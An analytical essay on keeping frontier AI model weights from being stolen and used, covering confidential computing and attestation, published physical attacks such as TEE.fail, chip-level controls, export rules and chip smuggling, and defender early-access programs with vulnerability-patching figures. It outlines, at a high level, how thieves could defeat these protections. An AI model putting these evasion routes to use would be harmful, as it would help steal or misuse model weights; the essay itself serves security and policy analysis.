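Model weights are hard to keep encrypted because a model needs them in readable form to run. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. A commercial model runs all day on many chips, so its weights must stay readable on those chips, whereas a nuclear weapon may never need to be unlocked.

Confidential computing uses hardware to restrict who can read data while a computer is using it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on Nvidia's chips. The main processor encrypts the memory of a protected area with keys that the machine's other software never has. Nvidia's version extends the protected area to the AI chips and encrypts the connections between them.

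Before sending the key that decrypts the weights, the developer can require a check called attestation. The machine produces a signed report of its hardware and software, and the developer's key server compares the report with the expected configuration. If they match, the server sends the key, and the machine decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

This would stop someone who copies files from a storage server or walks out with a disk. It should also stop a hacker who takes over the machine's operating system, or a cloud company's administrator who misuses their access. In each case the thief gets only encrypted weights.

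Encryption wouldn't stop a thief who steals the key or finds a flaw in the approved software that handles the readable weights. A thief could also get the weights through an employee, since the researchers who train and study a model may need readable weights for their work. If the developer doesn't know about the theft and hasn't destroyed the key, a thief could keep an encrypted copy and try to steal the key later.

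### The limits of protected hardware

Even in Nvidia's protected mode, the weights are unencrypted in the AI chip's own memory. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that decrypting them every time the model used them would be too slow, so the chip only controls which programs can read this memory. The protection therefore depends on the access controls having no serious flaw.

In autumn 2025, researchers published several physical attacks on the processors this protection relies on. Keysight (2025) described the first two on October 22. At that point, the researchers hadn't been able to test Intel's newer system because their equipment worked only with an older type of memory. Six days later, Intel acknowledged in *TEE.fail* (2025) that one of the two teams had extended its method to newer memory and to several recent generations of Intel's server processors.

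Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple. The attacker must control the operating system and place a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The attack matters for AI because the chain of trust in Nvidia's system includes the main processor. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation".

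If attestation fails, a thief might get a key server to send the key to an unprotected machine. Keysight points out that the server can't distinguish a processor's own signature from one made by someone who has extracted its signing key. One successful attack can therefore undermine trust in every machine of that type. A developer could reduce this danger by accepting attestation reports only from machines it has inspected, so that the thief would have to tamper with one of those.

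Chipmakers have long excluded physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. Schneier on Security objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The objection is fair when a developer runs its models in another company's data center and wants protection from that company's staff. But a remote hacker can't fit a device to a memory slot, so the hardware is still a serious obstacle to most outside thieves. It is much less reliable against technicians in the building, including any sent by a government.

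It is also hard to judge how many other flaws exist. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an outside study of Nvidia's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Cost and use in 2026

Protected hardware was on sale in 2026, and how much it reduces performance depends on the work. NVIDIA reports that models ran on it at up to 98 percent of their normal speed. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that the total output of a server handling requests fell by 13 to 27 percent. NVIDIA's figure is a best case, so the two results are compatible. Yin and Wang found almost no slowdown in the chips' own arithmetic, and traced most of the loss to moving data between the main processor and the AI chips.

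At those rates, a developer would need 15 to 37 percent more servers to produce the same output. That is expensive for a company with large data centers, but not prohibitive if it believes a theft could cause a disaster.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because a thief needs only one readable copy and can look for it on the least protected machine. Nvidia says its protected mode works across up to eight chips in its B200 and B300 servers. Eight chips are enough to load Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends 64 or more. Developers also use other companies' chips. elsiejang1 noted in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's own AI chips, which Anthropic uses alongside Amazon's and Nvidia's, did not yet support confidential computing.

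### Tying a model to particular chips

A developer could scramble the weights so that the model gives correct answers only when they are combined with a secret stored inside approved chips. A thief who had taken the scrambled files but couldn't get the secret would get only gibberish from the model.

Scrambling the weights with a key kept inside the chip is in effect another form of encryption. Like other encryption, it does not stop a thief who obtains the unscrambled weights from running them on any suitable hardware, because the arithmetic is the same everywhere. Lighter scrambling is faster but may be easier to undo. Researchers have recovered the weights from some experimental designs that saved time by reusing a fixed secret.

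A more ambitious approach is to change the chips. Gomes discusses proposals for chips that verify what they are running, limit how many copies of a model run at once, or cap the computing power available to unverified work. If every suitable chip had these controls, even a thief with readable weights would struggle to use them.

The controls would have to allow only approved models, because a thief could easily evade a list of stolen ones by fine-tuning the weights slightly so that the file no longer matches the original. But this rule would also require permission for ordinary work, such as a student's experiment or a hospital's adaptation of an open-weight model. Gomes acknowledges the difficulty of verifying chips at this scale while protecting civil liberties.

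A thief could also use chips made before the controls were introduced. Kimi K3 already runs on H200s, which are older than the chips it was designed for. A government with its own chip industry could leave the controls out of the chips it makes. Gomes presents these controls as something to build, and no leading developer is publicly known to rely on them to protect a frontier model.

### Restricting computing power

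Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips, though it has revised the rules several times. Governments can also require cloud companies to check who rents chips from them. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train large models. The reporting rule wouldn't catch someone who was only running a stolen model.

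Smugglers have gotten large numbers of chips past the export rules. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about eight months, falsifying shipping papers to hide where the chips were going. The US Justice Department had broken up the network by December 2025.

The network would have moved about 5,300 chips if all of them had been H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. The table compares that number with how many a thief would need.

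| What the thief wants to run | H200s needed | Share of 5,300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of a model with 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 8 | 0.15% |
| One copy of a model with 5 trillion, one byte each | 36 | 0.7% |
| Enough copies of Kimi K3 for 10,000 requests at once | Nearly 3,000 | 56% |

If customs officers had seized 99 percent of those chips, the remaining 53 could still have run six copies of the smaller model. Export controls can limit how many copies a rival state runs, which is useful because its plans may depend on running thousands. But they can't realistically keep eight chips away from a determined buyer, and they don't apply to a criminal who lives in a country where the chips are legal.

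Checks by cloud companies are more likely to catch a careless thief, and they leave records for the police. But a thief can use a front company or a stolen identity, and renting one server looks like ordinary business. Gomes cites a study that found cloud centers with AI chips in 30 countries, so a thief could also look for a provider with weaker checks.

Confidential computing makes such checks harder. The hardware that prevents a cloud company from inspecting a developer's weights in memory also prevents it from inspecting a stolen model. The company could still see who was paying and how heavily they were using the chips. It could refuse to offer protected servers to new customers, though some of those customers would have medical records or trade secrets to protect.

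Gomes also argues that restrictions can drive users toward smugglers and foreign providers, where there is less oversight. This is a good reason not to make ordinary access too difficult, but someone who has stolen a frontier model is already trying to avoid oversight. The bigger weakness of these controls is that a thief needs only a small number of chips.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can also give defenders access to a model before attackers have anything as good, which reduces the harm the model could do if stolen. By late 2026, the three best-known American developers all had programs for this.

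Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. In October, Anthropic merged it with another program to form three levels of access, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its program, Daybreak, in August, days after delaying the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability. Daybreak has one level of access for general defensive work and another for research that includes testing attacks. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support, with priority for organizations such as water companies and local governments. About 2,000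 organizations and workspaces already had approval.

Google's Fairwind program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber restrictions, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model.

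### How much have defenders fixed?

Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which many companies depend on but volunteers often maintain. The November figures below come from Anthropic (2026), which tracks the flaws its models find in this software. The May figures come from Anthropic's earlier update and the Cloud Security Alliance.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
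| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known fix tripled. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of these reports without an independent check, so some of them are wrong.

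*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a harsher account. It counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and compares them with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Anthropic reports a higher total of 629 fixes, perhaps because the public ledger withholds details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

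VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had assessed 34 and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Outside firms that check some of Anthropic's findings had confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. The firms' figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may see no need to fix, and curl is only one project, so neither number shows how accurate the remaining reports are.

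VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published flaws it attributes to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. The low number could mean that the flaws were never very useful, or that the program is working, since attackers should rarely get to use a flaw that defenders find and fix first.

Companies that repair their own code can move faster than volunteers, who may have to do the work in the evenings. A large software company can assign staff to it. Anthropic said that business customers had used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

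### Can defenders fix enough?

After developers fix the flaws that one model finds, a newer model can still find more. Shao reports that researchers using OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox, months after Mozilla's 271 repairs. They also developed working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux's core software, more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the Firefox flaws may have been in newer code, but the results suggest that a thief who steals the latest model will find many flaws that earlier models missed.

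A thief needs only one way in. If a network has ten flaws that would each let a thief in, and defenders have a 90 percent chance of fixing each one, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Repairs work better against attacks that need several flaws in sequence. If an attack needs three flaws and defenders have a 50 percent chance of fixing each one, the chance that all three remain is only 12.5 percent.

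Early access works against every attacker, including those with free models or illegally resold accounts, but it does little outside cybersecurity. It also gives dangerous abilities to more people, any of whom might misuse them. And it leaves the developer holding a long list of unrepaired flaws, which an intruder who came for the weights would probably want as well.

### Would this be as good as weaponization?

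In Bunn's example, a group with fissile material has a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb. A competent thief with stolen weights might have a 90 percent chance of getting the model running. To reduce that to 40 percent through encryption alone, about 56 percent of thefts would have to yield encrypted files without the key (0.44 × 0.9 ≈ 0.4). With Mueller's even odds on each of ten weaponization steps, a group would have about a 0.1 percent chance of completing them all. To reduce the weights thief's chance to that level, 99.9 percent of thefts would have to yield only encrypted files without the key.

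Encryption seems able to stop criminals from using stolen weights, if the developer encrypts every copy and tightly limits who can use the keys. Many intruders will take whatever files they can reach, and those may not include a key. Encryption seems much less likely to stop a government that plans for years and can recruit an employee or send someone into a data center. Anyone skilled enough to reach the weights is also more likely than average to get the key.

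Encryption, like the difficulty of building a bomb, stops weak groups more often than advanced states. But a state that builds a bomb doesn't make it easier for a gang elsewhere to build one, whereas if a state gets readable weights and someone leaks or sells them, no later recipient has to get past the encryption.

The other measures add little once a thief can read the weights. Chip controls aren't in place, and export rules can't stop a thief from getting a single server. Fixing software vulnerabilities reduces the damage from hacking, but too slowly to prevent most of it. Filtering the training data could make even a readable model less useful for biological weapons, though not for most other purposes.

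Encryption also depends on people running it correctly every day, whereas the difficulty of building a bomb can't be removed by accident. One unencrypted backup or misplaced key can defeat encryption, and mistakes in running safeguards can go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic, for example, accidentally failed to apply its biological filters to contractors for almost a year.
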